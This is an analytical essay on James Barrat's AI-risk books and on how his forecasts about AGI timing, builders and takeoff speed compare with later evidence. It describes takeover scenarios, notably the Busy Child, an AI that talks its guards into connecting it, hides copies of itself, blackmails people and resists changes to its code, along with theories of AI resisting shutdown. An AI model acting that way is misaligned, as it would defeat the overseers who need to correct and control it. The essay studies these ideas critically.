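# James Barrat's The Intelligence Explosion (2025) and his changing AI forecasts

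## The two books and the argument they share

James Barrat is a documentary filmmaker who has written two books on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era* was published in October 2013, and *The Intelligence Explosion: When AI Beats Humans at Everything* on 2 September 2025, almost three years after the release of ChatGPT. (The 2025 date is from *James Barrat*, by his publisher's speakers' bureau, Macmillan Speakers; some early notices, such as Kirkus Reviews' *The Intelligence Explosion*, give 16 September.) In both books he argues that people are building machines more intelligent than themselves, have no reliable way to make those machines' goals match their own, and will probably lose control of the future as a result.

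### From film to AI

Barrat has spent most of his career in television, making films for National Geographic, PBS, Discovery and other broadcasters, including *The Gospel of Judas* (2006), *Herod's Lost Tomb* and *Facing Suicide* (2022). He told Smithsonian Magazine that he came to AI in 2000 while working on a film about *2001: A Space Odyssey*, for which he interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. Kurzweil and Brooks were relaxed about sharing the planet with smarter machines, but Clarke thought machines would eventually dominate mankind. "Intelligence will win out," he told Barrat, whose account of the meeting appears in infoproc's *Our Final Invention* (2016).

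Danaylov (2013), in *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention*, wrote that the Clarke interview changed Barrat's views entirely. Barrat himself later described a slower change in WXXI's *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming* (2026), a public-broadcasting interview. He said that when he began the book around 2009, he still meant it to be a celebration, with the internet as a kind of giant emerging brain. He changed course because the AI experts he went to hear kept mentioning, in the last minutes of their lectures, that the technology might escape control or destroy people. He remembered calling this "the five minute problem" in the book. The printed chapter title is "The two-minute problem", so he probably misremembered it, and interviews should be treated with some care where they are the only evidence of what he wrote.

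"I didn't originate most of these ideas," Barrat told WXXI. He credited them to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has worked on the risk of extinction from AI since 2000, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The blogger Peter (2014), reviewing *Our Final Invention*, likewise saw it as a more organised but less rigorous presentation of Yudkowsky's ideas. Barrat contributed more through his reporting, and the best example is what he reported about the man who first described an intelligence explosion.

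### The terms

Barrat defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems in a variety of unfamiliar environments, and credits the definition to Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is an AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. A chess program is narrow AI because it can beat people at chess but do nothing else. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI far more capable than any human at solving problems across domains. Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people want.

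Recursive self-improvement is the process that would lead from AGI to superintelligence. An AI improves its own design, or builds its successor, so that each version is better at making the next. Barrat opens *Our Final Invention* with an imaginary program, the Busy Child, that rewrites its own code and gains 3 percent in intelligence each time. The gains compound, so after *n* rewrites the program's intelligence is 1.03ⁿ times its starting level. Twenty-four rewrites double it, and about 234 multiply it a thousandfold. This result depends on the gain staying at 3 percent, and growth would slow if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

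The idea that this process would quickly carry machines far beyond human intelligence comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. In 1960 IBM asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units). The possibility that a machine could learn led him to think about one that could improve itself. In a 1965 paper, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

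Writers on AI constantly quote that passage, but they tend to leave out two details that Barrat includes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, a chapter of the 2013 book. Good began the paper by stating that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early. And he called it the last invention people need ever make only on condition that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat then travelled to Blacksburg, Virginia, where Good had spent his last decades, and obtained from Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, a biographical note that Good had written in 1998 and never read out. In it Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping a machine takeover. The note is a valuable find for the history of the idea but weaker evidence for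 the danger, since Good gives only one reason, competition, and doesn't develop it into an argument.

Researchers now use Good's term somewhat differently. In a conversation recorded in October 2025, the AI risk analyst Ajeya Cotra used it for a period when AI automates AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper that the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, concerns AI that could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Neither usage requires a single machine to rewrite its own code in isolation.

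Omohundro supplied the other half of the theory in a 2008 paper on what he called basic AI drives. An AI with almost any goal will fail to reach it if someone switches the AI off, and will usually achieve more of it with more energy, money or computing power. An AI that picks its actions by how well they serve its goal will therefore tend to protect itself and acquire resources, even though nobody programmed it to do either. The examples Barrat gave Smithsonian Magazine were deliberately harmless goals: exploring space, playing chess and picking stocks. He has also said that Omohundro "proved mathematically" that AIs will behave this way, using the economic theory of rational agents. Such a proof covers only agents that meet its assumptions, and only experiments can settle how closely any actual AI resembles an agent that steadily pursues a goal.

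### The argument in five steps

The reasoning is the same in 2013 and 2025:

1. Intelligence gives control. People steer the future because they are the most intelligent creatures on the planet, although others are faster and stronger.
2. Machines will reach human-level intelligence and pass it, because companies and governments are racing to build AGI and because an AGI could improve itself.
3. Machines of that kind will seek resources and resist shutdown, whatever goals they start with.
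4. Nobody knows how to align them.
5. People therefore lose control of the future to machines whose goals may leave no room for them.

The first step is Clarke's, almost word for word, and Barrat still quotes it in his own summary of the new book (*How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*). It leaves out physical ability, which Scientific American's review of *Our Final Invention* included when it restated the premise, crediting human dominance to "our smarts (and our capable hands)". A program in a data centre has no hands, so Barrat has to explain how thinking turns into power. In the Busy Child story, the machine talks its guards into connecting it to the internet, perhaps by promising protection from a rival nation's AI. It then hides copies of itself on other computers, takes over electricity and water systems, and blackmails people into making whatever it needs. Each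 stage is imaginable, but the story works because Barrat makes the machine a thousand times more intelligent than any human, which lets him assume it could overcome almost any obstacle.

Barrat supports the second step with two arguments, one that human-level AI is possible and another that it is coming. The first draws on work by Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, and holds that if the brain's processes amount to a series of instructions, a computer can carry them out too. Barrat also sees no reason for intelligence to stop at the human level, given the gaps in intelligence between dogs and chimpanzees and between chimpanzees and people. The second argument, from trends, is looser. Kurzweil pointed out to him that computing power grows exponentially while the human brain stays the same. But processing speed is not the same as problem-solving ability, and the Scientific American reviewer,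 who broadly sympathised, said only that more computing power makes AIs more intelligent "in some ways".

Barrat took care in 2013 to explain that the third step does not claim machines will hate people, which is a common misreading. Farmers plough up the burrows of field mice without any ill will towards the mice, and a superintelligence could treat people the same way if it had a use for their land, power supply or atoms.

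The argument then depends on the fourth step. If someone worked out how to align a superintelligence before building one, the outcome could be good even if the first two steps were true, with cures for diseases and solutions to problems that people have never solved. Good's condition that the machine be docile applies to this step. Barrat gives two grounds for pessimism. One is that people state goals badly. His 2013 example was Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, under which a fictional robot walks in circles, caught between obeying an order and protecting itself. His 2025 examples are an AI that eliminates cancer by eliminating people and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, which turns all matter into paperclips because nobody told it where to stop.

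Barrat's other reason for concern is that developers cannot see inside the systems they build. In 2013 he wrote that neural networks were "black box" systems, whose outputs nobody could predict and whose safety nobody could verify. He now says the same of chatbots, which are very large neural networks. This concern has held up better than the stories about literal-minded robots, and people in the industry accept much of it. In a clip that WXXI played during the 2026 interview, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he did not think anyone had yet found a way to align "a super powerful system".

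In 2013, most AI researchers dismissed the idea of an AI takeover, according to the Scientific American review, and the few who worked on AGI disagreed about what would happen and when.

### What the 2025 book adds

When Barrat wrote *Our Final Invention*, the systems he feared did not exist. The famous machines were IBM's Deep Blue, which played chess, and Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Neural networks recognised handwriting and helped banks approve credit. His list of organisations that hoped to reach human-level AI included Google, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and small companies such as Novamente, Numenta and Vicarious Systems. OpenAI had not yet been founded. So the sixteen chapters in the book's contents list deal mostly with ideas and the people who held them, with titles such as "Four basic drives", "The law of accelerating returns", "The Singularitarian" and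 "A hard takeoff".

ChatGPT renewed interest in the old book, which Quercus reissued in Britain in July 2023, according to London Review Bookshop's *Our Final Invention* (2023). It also gave Barrat a new subject in generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code from patterns learned in training data. The contents list of *The Intelligence Explosion* has thirteen chapters between a prologue and an epilogue, and several early ones cover generative AI. Two chapters headed "Under the hood" explain how these systems work and how they fail; the second is subtitled "unreliable, unpredictable, and illegal". The next chapter is "Generative AI on trial". A long reader summary on Goodreads describes Barrat's treatment of the copyright lawsuits, in which authors and artists object to companies training models on their work without consent or payment.

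The intelligence explosion takes up three chapters in the 2025 book, up from one in the 2013 book: "lighting the fuse", "two roads to ignition" and "countdown". A chapter on "The alignment problem" follows them.

The two routes matter more to the argument than the new material on chatbots. In an excerpt from *The Intelligence Explosion* published by Big Think, Barrat (2025) describes a "slow route" on which people lose control through the labour market. He quotes the AI safety researcher Peter Park, who believes that big technology companies intend to reduce people's economic leverage to zero and that people will lose their ability to defend their rights soon afterwards. On this route, people lose their jobs, then their money, then their influence over politicians, without any machine having to resist shutdown or seize a power grid. Someone who doubts the third step of the main argument could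 still accept the slow route, but would need different evidence to judge it.

St. Martin's Press sells the full text, and Macmillan Audio sells a recording of Barrat reading it, which runs eight hours and 26 minutes. Much less is free to read, namely the Big Think excerpt, his five-point summary for the Next Big Idea Club, the contents list, and the lines that reviewers quote. Interviews fill some of the gaps, including one with WXXI and a March 2026 podcast, Byford and Barrat's *109. Intelligence explosion with James Barrat*. The free material establishes what he argues about jobs and the overall danger, but the only free evidence for "countdown" is the title and whatever he has said aloud since. More of the 2013 book is free to read because websites reprinted its first chapter and the one on Good.

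### Forecasts and warnings

Barrat has a reputation for having predicted the present, but testing it requires deciding what counts as a prediction. A checkable forecast names an event clearly enough for people to agree on whether it happened, and a date by which it should happen. Kurzweil has made several, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) lists some of them. In 1990 he said that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. He has also said that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can, which can't be checked yet. Even dated forecasts can be disputed. In 2010 Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86 percent, but some independent estimates were much lower.

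A good forecast also includes a probability. Forecasters commonly grade these with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. One score proves little, but the average over many forecasts shows whether a forecaster is knowledgeable or merely confident.

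In its description of *Our Final Invention*, the publisher wrote, "In as little as a decade, AI could match and then surpass human intelligence." The word "could" commits nobody to any likelihood, so the sentence would still have been true if AI had made no progress at all by 2023. When WXXI introduced Barrat in 2026, it attributed the warning to him rather than to the publisher.

Barrat himself went further in the first chapter, writing that human extinction through AI is "not just possible, but likely if we do not begin preparing" with great care. This forecast gives an event, a rough probability and a condition, but no date. If people are still here in fifty years, Barrat could say that they prepared in time or that the danger has yet to arrive. He meant the sentence to change what people do, and if it does, it will later look like a failed forecast.

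Some of his other statements are easier to judge, such as his expectation that a government agency would build AGI first, which he now considers his biggest mistake. The job-loss figures in the Big Think excerpt also look checkable, but they come from Adecco, Goldman Sachs, the Brookings Institution and McKinsey, so any errors would be mainly theirs.

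## When human-level AI arrives, and who builds it

Barrat has rarely named a year in which he expects AGI. His clearest estimate, from a 2017 interview, is around 2030. Other dates attributed to him come from his publisher, people he polled, or unidentified experts.

| Year | Claim | Whose claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | AI could match and pass human intelligence "in as little as a decade" | The publisher of *Our Final Invention*; Barrat also used the phrase | The decade ended without AGI, but "could" ruled nothing out |
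| 2013 | Machines will equal and then surpass people "in this century" | Barrat | Open |
| 2013 | The more time he spends with AI makers, the sooner he expects AGI | Barrat | No date to check |
| 2017 | AGI in 2045, the mean answer in a poll | AI makers whom Barrat polled | Open |
| 2017 | AGI in about 2030, perhaps as early as 2025 | Barrat, agreeing with Kurzweil | 2025 passed without AGI; 2030 is open |
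| 2017 | Machines more intelligent than people "in the next decade or two" | Barrat | Open until 2037 |
| About 2023 | AGI is five years away | Unnamed "AI experts" | Open until about 2028 |
| 2025 | Predictions for 2026, 2028 and 2035 | Unknown | No evidence that they are Barrat's |
| 2026 | AGI "hasn't been created yet" | Barrat | Probably still true, since models remain weak at tasks that need judgement |

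### From "this century" to 2030

Barrat is partly responsible for the line about a decade. In Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, an interview about his first book, he asked readers to imagine a scenario in which, "in as little as a decade", half a dozen companies and nations had computers that rivalled or surpassed human intelligence. But when he summarised his thesis at the start of the interview, he said only that scientists would build such machines "in this century". The first phrase implies a date as early as 2023, while the second allows one as late as 2099, so admirers and critics can each quote the interview to support their view of him.

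The 2013 book is no more exact in the passages that John (2016) quotes in *James Barrat's "Our Final Invention"*, a critical review. Barrat wrote that AGI would arrive "much sooner than we think" (p. 147) and that the more time he spent with AI makers and their work, "the sooner I think AGI will get here" (p. 265). The second remark explains how he formed his view, but it also shows a weakness in it. People who build AI know the subject better than outsiders, but few of them would devote a career to AGI if they thought it was centuries away. A reporter who spends years with them will therefore hear short estimates whether or not they are right.

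By 2017 Barrat was willing to name a year. In *A conversation with James Barrat*, an interview on the geology blog Mountain Beltway, he first said that nobody could get the answer right. He then cited the poll's mean of 2045 and said that recent advances in neural networks had moved AGI closer. He agreed with Kurzweil on "about 2030" (Kurzweil's own date is 2029) and added that it might come as early as 2025. His reason was deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. While he was writing *Our Final Invention*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had told him that the field needed a technical breakthrough, and Barrat now thought deep learning was probably it.

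This is his best forecast about timing. He named a year and gave a reason, more than five years before ChatGPT appeared. But he gave no probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it.

The five-year estimate in the table comes from a page by Wolfman Productions, a speakers' agency. The agency writes that "Barrat's 2015 predictions are reality today", without saying what he predicted, and then reports that AI experts think AGI is five years away. The estimate is therefore the experts', not Barrat's, though he may well agree with it. The page is undated, but its enthusiastic description of ChatGPT and Bing's chatbot suggests early 2023.

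### The AGI-11 survey

The poll that Barrat cited in 2017 was almost certainly one he had run with Goertzel after AGI-11, the 2011 meeting of Goertzel's annual conference on AGI. *AGI-11 survey* (Mills, 2018) reports that they emailed two questions to the more than 200 people who had registered, and that 60 answered both. The first question asked when AGI, "however I define it", would be "effectively implemented", with five answers to choose from. *h+ Magazine* published the original write-up, and Wait But Why (2015), a popular two-part essay on superintelligence, gives the percentages.

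| Answer | Share of replies | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 42% | 42% |
| 2030–2049 | 25% | 67% |
| 2050–2099 | 20% | 87% |
| After 2100 | 10% | 97% |
| Never | 2% | 99% |

The percentages correspond to 25, 15, 12, 6 and 1 people, a total of 59 rather than 60, so either one reply went missing or one of the percentages is slightly too low. If the missing person chose "before 2030", for example, the first share should be 43 percent. The discrepancy is too small to affect anything that follows.

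The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ordered from earliest to latest. Since 42 percent chose a date before 2030 and 67 percent chose one before 2050, the median falls in the band from 2030 to 2049. If the answers in that band are spread evenly over its twenty years, the median is 2030 + 20 × (50 − 42) / 25, or about 2036.

Barrat's mean of 2045 is harder to explain. Calculating a mean requires a year for every answer, but "never" has no year and "after 2100" could stand for 2101 or 3000. Suppose "never" is left out and the bands that end by 2100 are given their midpoints (2020, 2040 and 2075). The mean is then 2046 if "after 2100" is taken as 2110, 2055 if it is taken as 2200, and about 2138 if it is taken as 3000. The year chosen for that last group, a tenth of the respondents, can therefore shift the mean by nearly a century. Barrat may have made assumptions like those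 that give 2046, or he may have mixed up the poll with Kurzweil's date for the singularity, which is also 2045.

A bigger problem is that people who believe AGI is impossible have little reason to attend an AGI conference, and just one respondent chose "never". Fewer than a third of those registered replied, and they may have differed from the rest. The phrase "however I define it" also let respondents date different events. One might have meant a machine that holds a convincing conversation, and another a machine that does original science. Many respondents complained about the questions and wanted more or different options.

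Similar polls from the period gave somewhat later dates than the AGI-11 poll. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, which covers 21 people at the 2009 conference, gives 2040 as the median date for an even chance of AI passing a Turing test (conversing so well that a judge takes it for a person). Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) found a median of 2050 for human-level AI among 35 respondents at an Oxford conference. A larger survey that Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran at several conferences in 2013 gave 2040. The agreement among the polls is weak support for any of them, because most drew on the same small community. Sandberg wrote on his blog, aleph.se (2011), that a small study of a self-selected group "doesn't prove anything in particular".

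In their second question, Barrat and Goertzel asked respondents to say true or false to whether AGI would be a net positive for humankind. About 85 percent said true. So although Barrat can cite the survey to support an early date, it gives little support to his warning.

### What the 2025 book predicts

The only sign of dated forecasts in *The Intelligence Explosion* is Matt Kelland's Goodreads review of an advance copy. He complained that predictions about 2026 would soon be irrelevant and that predicting 2028 or 2035 was foolish, but he did not say what the predictions were or who had made them. Barrat quotes many experts in the book, so the dates could easily be theirs, and the predictions might concern jobs or elections rather than AGI. Kelland might also have picked the years himself to make a general point.

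Some readers came away thinking AGI was near. Erin Clemence, another Goodreads reviewer, took Barrat to believe that "if we aren't there already, we are pretty close" to AI surpassing human intelligence. But the book's argument doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, wrote in his blurb that AGI may be years or even decades away, and that Barrat is right that people are unprepared.

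### The evidence in late 2026

Barrat told WXXI in May 2026 that AGI "hasn't been created yet". He thought people were getting close to creating machines smarter than themselves, but he gave no new date. His 2030 forecast has just over three years left. Three kinds of evidence bear on it, each concerning a different milestone.

The first comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its researchers give models and skilled people the same tasks, and record how long the people take. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons are doubling about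 every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the horizon would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in autumn 2028.

That would fit Barrat's forecast very well, but a long time horizon is not AGI. The tasks are mostly software tasks with answers that can be checked, and the measure only requires a model to succeed half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how models did on some vaguer work. When METR's researchers asked models to design new evaluations of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards success and works best where a computer can check the result at once. The choice of a promising research direction can't be checked that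 quickly. AGI in Barrat's sense needs this kind of judgement too, so his forecast depends heavily on how far skill at checkable tasks carries over.

A narrower milestone than AGI, and one that may come sooner, is the "superhuman AI researcher." *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when this will exist, meaning roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of these forecasters, who work with the AI Futures Project, now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They moved their forecasts earlier because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible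 for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. However, METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, so the new forecasts depend heavily on an uncertain estimate.

The third milestone is the closest to AGI, and its forecast dates are much later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, panellists estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens within the century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. This is a harder test than AGI as Barrat uses the term, because it requires success in every such occupation rather than at "nearly any" task, and a 90th-percentile professional is well above an ordinary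 worker.

Leaving out the AGI-11 respondents who answered "after 2100" or "never", which roughly matches the panel's assumption, moves the 2011 median from 2036 to about 2031. Conference attendees in 2011 therefore expected AGI nearly two decades earlier than experts do now, after fifteen years of rapid progress. The panel's stricter definition explains some of the gap, and much of the rest is probably because the conference attracted believers in AGI.

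But the panel may be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what AI achieved over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. This doesn't prove that any given forecast for AGI is too late, since the last obstacles could be the hardest. But it is a reason to treat 2050 as uncertain, particularly as the panel answered in April and May, before METR's latest results. Barrat's 2030 is earlier than most experts expect, but it is much easier to defend now than when he gave it.

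### Companies and secret budgets

Barrat is less happy with his forecast about who would build AGI. "What I got really wrong," he told WXXI, was that he hadn't expected private companies to get there first. He had thought the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, or some other part of the government would do it. He based this on the NSA's funding, which he remembered as a $50 billion "black budget" (secret funds) at a time when most of today's leading AI companies did not exist.

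That sum was too large, since documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 put the whole US intelligence budget at $52.6 billion, of which the NSA received about $10.8 billion. Even so, the agency was rich by the standards of AI research at the time, and it had had technical successes. In 2013 Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that the NSA's data-mining tools had let it search email and the records of millions of phone calls. It was reasonable to suspect that such an agency was also ahead in AI.

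The theory did not account for how much more a company could gain from AGI, although Barrat had explained this in the same interview. He said that human-level intelligence for the price of a computer would be "the most lucrative commodity in history", and that profit was the main motive in the race. A government agency has to live within its budget, but a company can raise more money as its product improves and use that money to outbid the government for staff. By 2017 Barrat had noticed this happening. He told Mountain Beltway that the military had plenty of money but that the best programmers had gone to Google, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Baidu and other companies.

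His public statements in 2013 were also less one-sided than his later confession suggests. He told Smithsonian that AGI was "job number one" for Google, IBM and several smaller companies, then added DARPA, the NSA and foreign governments. Perhaps he privately favoured the NSA, or perhaps his memory has simplified what he thought. Either way, expecting a government to build AGI first was not unusual. When Sandberg and Bostrom asked attendees at their conference in 2011 who was likely to create machine intelligence, the leading answers were industry, academia and the military or government.

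Barrat says nobody has built AGI yet, so a government could still be first. A secret project would be hard to detect, so the lack of public evidence for one proves little. But it would need many excellent AI researchers, and Barrat had already seen in 2017 that they were going elsewhere.

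## Runaway self-improvement and human survival

Barrat expects superintelligence to follow soon after the first AGI, whoever builds it. His argument depends heavily on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AGI leads to superintelligence. If takeoff lasts a few days, the builders get one chance to align the machine and governments have no time to respond. If it lasts twenty years, people could notice problems and fix some of them.

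### From two days to "days or months"

In the opening chapter of *Our Final Invention*, the Busy Child program takes "just minutes" for each rewrite of itself, and in two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human. These figures are consistent: if the program starts the two days at human level, a thousandfold gain takes about 234 rewrites, or one about every 12 minutes. At that rate, its intelligence doubles every 4.8 hours and reaches ten times the human level in about 16 hours.

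This speed defeats the program's makers. They disconnect it from the internet in advance, but they put off making it friendly because it seems harmless. By the time they reconsider, it is too intelligent to let them alter its code. Barrat also concluded that the first advanced AI able to improve itself "is already the winner", because no rival could catch up.

The 2013 chapter on the intelligence explosion adds little about speed. Barrat calls Good's reasoning "a simple and elegant proof", but Good showed at most that each machine could design a better one, not how much better or how soon. The closest the chapter comes to a figure is a quoted guess by Good about cost rather than time. Good thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

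Barrat was vaguer about timing in 2025. In his summary of *The Intelligence Explosion* he wrote that after AGI "things could escalate quickly", perhaps before people have time to react, but he gave no number of days or years. Publishers Weekly quotes the book's description of a superintelligence "a million times more intelligent" than humans. Barrat had already written "a thousand, a million, an uncountable number of times" in 2013, in a passage that his publisher reprinted in a textbook, so the figure does not show that his estimate had risen from the Busy Child's thousand.

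Barrat made his clearest statement about speed to WXXI in May 2026. He said that once an AI is as smart as people, its intelligence will double regularly, probably within days or months, "from now until the end of time". He expected it to be a million times more intelligent than people "in short order".

### Twenty doublings

Twenty doublings multiply a quantity by 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A millionfold gain therefore takes about twenty times the doubling time, whatever that is.

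| Doubling time | Thousandfold gain (10 doublings) | Millionfold gain (20 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 hours (the Busy Child) | 2 days | 4 days |
| 1 day | 10 days | 20 days |
| 1 month | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |

Barrat's "days or months" therefore gives a range of about three weeks to nearly two years, or longer if he meant several months per doubling. A government could pass a law in twenty months but probably not in twenty days.

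The table also assumes that the doubling time never changes. Suppose instead the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before. The twenty doublings needed for a millionfold gain then take (*r*²⁰ − 1) / (*r* − 1) months. That is about 187 months, or fifteen and a half years, if each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last (*r* = 1.2), and about five months if each takes 20 percent less time (*r* = 0.8). Good's reasoning suggests that doublings should get shorter, because a more intelligent machine is a better designer. But researchers usually find the easy improvements first, and later ones may need bigger experiments and more chips. Barrat gives no evidence about which effect is stronger.

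On WXXI, Barrat illustrated exponential growth with plants that double every few days on the surface of a pond. The example fits his argument poorly, because such plants stop doubling once they cover the pond. Barrat sees no such limit for intelligence, but his comparison of dogs, chimpanzees and people suggests only that something could be more intelligent than people. It doesn't show how long the next step would take.

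Doubling times are easy to get wrong because small changes in them have large effects, and Barrat gets one wrong in the Busy Child chapter. He imagines microscopic machines that copy themselves every minute and a half and number 68 billion after ten hours. At that rate they would pass 68 billion in 54 minutes. His ten-hour total is right only if each copy takes about 17 minutes.

A deeper problem is that nobody has defined a unit of intelligence. Barrat's definition is based on solving problems, but it doesn't explain what solving them "twice as well" would mean. The Busy Child measures itself with IQ tests, but an IQ score only compares a person with other people. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, which measures the spread of scores, at 15. A score a thousand times the average would be 6,660 standard deviations above it, which no test could measure.

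METR's time horizon is measured in hours of skilled human work, and at its recent doubling time of 3.6 months it would grow a millionfold in six years. But an AI that can finish a million times as much work before failing is not necessarily a million times more intelligent.

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk about runaway AI, opens with physicists in 1945 who wondered whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They could work out the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Barrat has no comparable laws for calculating a doubling time, so his estimate of "days or months" is a guess.

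### The objection from 2014

In a 2014 review on the Bayesian Investor blog, Peter called the possibility of superintelligence "in hours" the weakest claim in *Our Final Invention*. He wrote that many people who had worked on AGI thought it too improbable to deserve much attention, and that Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. He also asked why Barrat ignored the more complicated case in which an AGI takes years to become superhuman. The speed affects the rest of the book's argument because the first AGI is much more likely to take over the world if it surpasses everyone else within a day.

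Barrat shared a view that was common at the time. Byrnes (2025) writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that people concerned about AI a decade or two ago commonly imagined a small team whose unimpressive program became superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power.

The best reply to Peter is that takeoff can be dangerous without being that fast. The century of progress in a few years that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes could bring new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies before institutions adapt. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* suggests how this might start. A company that had automated the work of an AI researcher could run the equivalent of more than 100,000 times its present research staff. This automated workforce might then make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less, which would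 be equivalent to having 100,000 times as much computing power. That is 16.6 doublings, or one every 22 days over a year, which is within Barrat's range. But these are doublings of effective computing power, and nobody knows how much intelligence they would produce.

*Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion*, an Effective Altruism Forum post defending the idea, gives about a 60 percent chance of explosive growth, with the economy expanding by well over 10 percent a year. The forecast relies on current trends continuing, but economic growth can at least be measured. AI companies also take the danger seriously. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, a safety report on one of its models, includes progress too fast for human oversight among its threat models, but describes these as "abstract, uncertain, and novel".

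### How much AI is speeding up AI

Google DeepMind has since published evidence relevant to both the objection and the reply. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of AI capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

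The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the share of code changes with roughly 75 percent AI involvement rose from nearly 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September. Yet about 88 percent of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

The human share limits how fast the whole process can go. If people's work takes up a fifth of the total time, even an AI that did the rest instantly would make the process only five times faster. The Busy Child has no such limit because nobody reviews its code.

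In November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more excited, telling the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and its faster releases, which included four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next models. But Faisal points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

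Both statements could be true. New releases can come faster without capabilities growing faster, and AI may be a "major factor" because it keeps progress steady as the remaining problems get harder. Google also plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year, so it is hard to tell how much of any gain comes from AI. The effect may be larger at Anthropic, where METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast as before.

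None of this directly tests Barrat's claim, because his doublings begin with an AGI that doesn't exist yet. But the Busy Child was also improving itself before it reached human level, whereas real AI systems have needed people at almost every step. Peter's objection has therefore held up well so far. The slower version of the argument has also become more plausible, because it requires only that AI speeds up research and that the effect grows.

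### "Practically too late"

Barrat has become much more pessimistic about human survival. In 2013 he thought extinction was likely only if people failed to prepare. He compared AI's stage of development to that of nuclear fission in the 1930s, before anyone had built a bomb, and invited readers to join "the most important conversation humanity can have". In 2025, in lines quoted by Publishers Weekly, he promised "some hope in these pages but not much" and wrote that he didn't "think we're going to make it". He told WXXI in 2026 that it was "practically too late now" and that he felt bad for his children.

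Barrat seems to have changed his mind about people more than about machines. In the same interview, he said he had expected people to realise by now that AI is unlike other technologies. He added that he used to try to be measured but stopped because nobody with the power to change course was really doing anything. On this reading, he still holds his 2013 forecast but believes that people have not met its condition.

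Even so, at the end of the interview Barrat predicted that America and China would cooperate on the problem, "because I think we're going to get scared". If he believes that, "practically too late" is probably an exaggeration.

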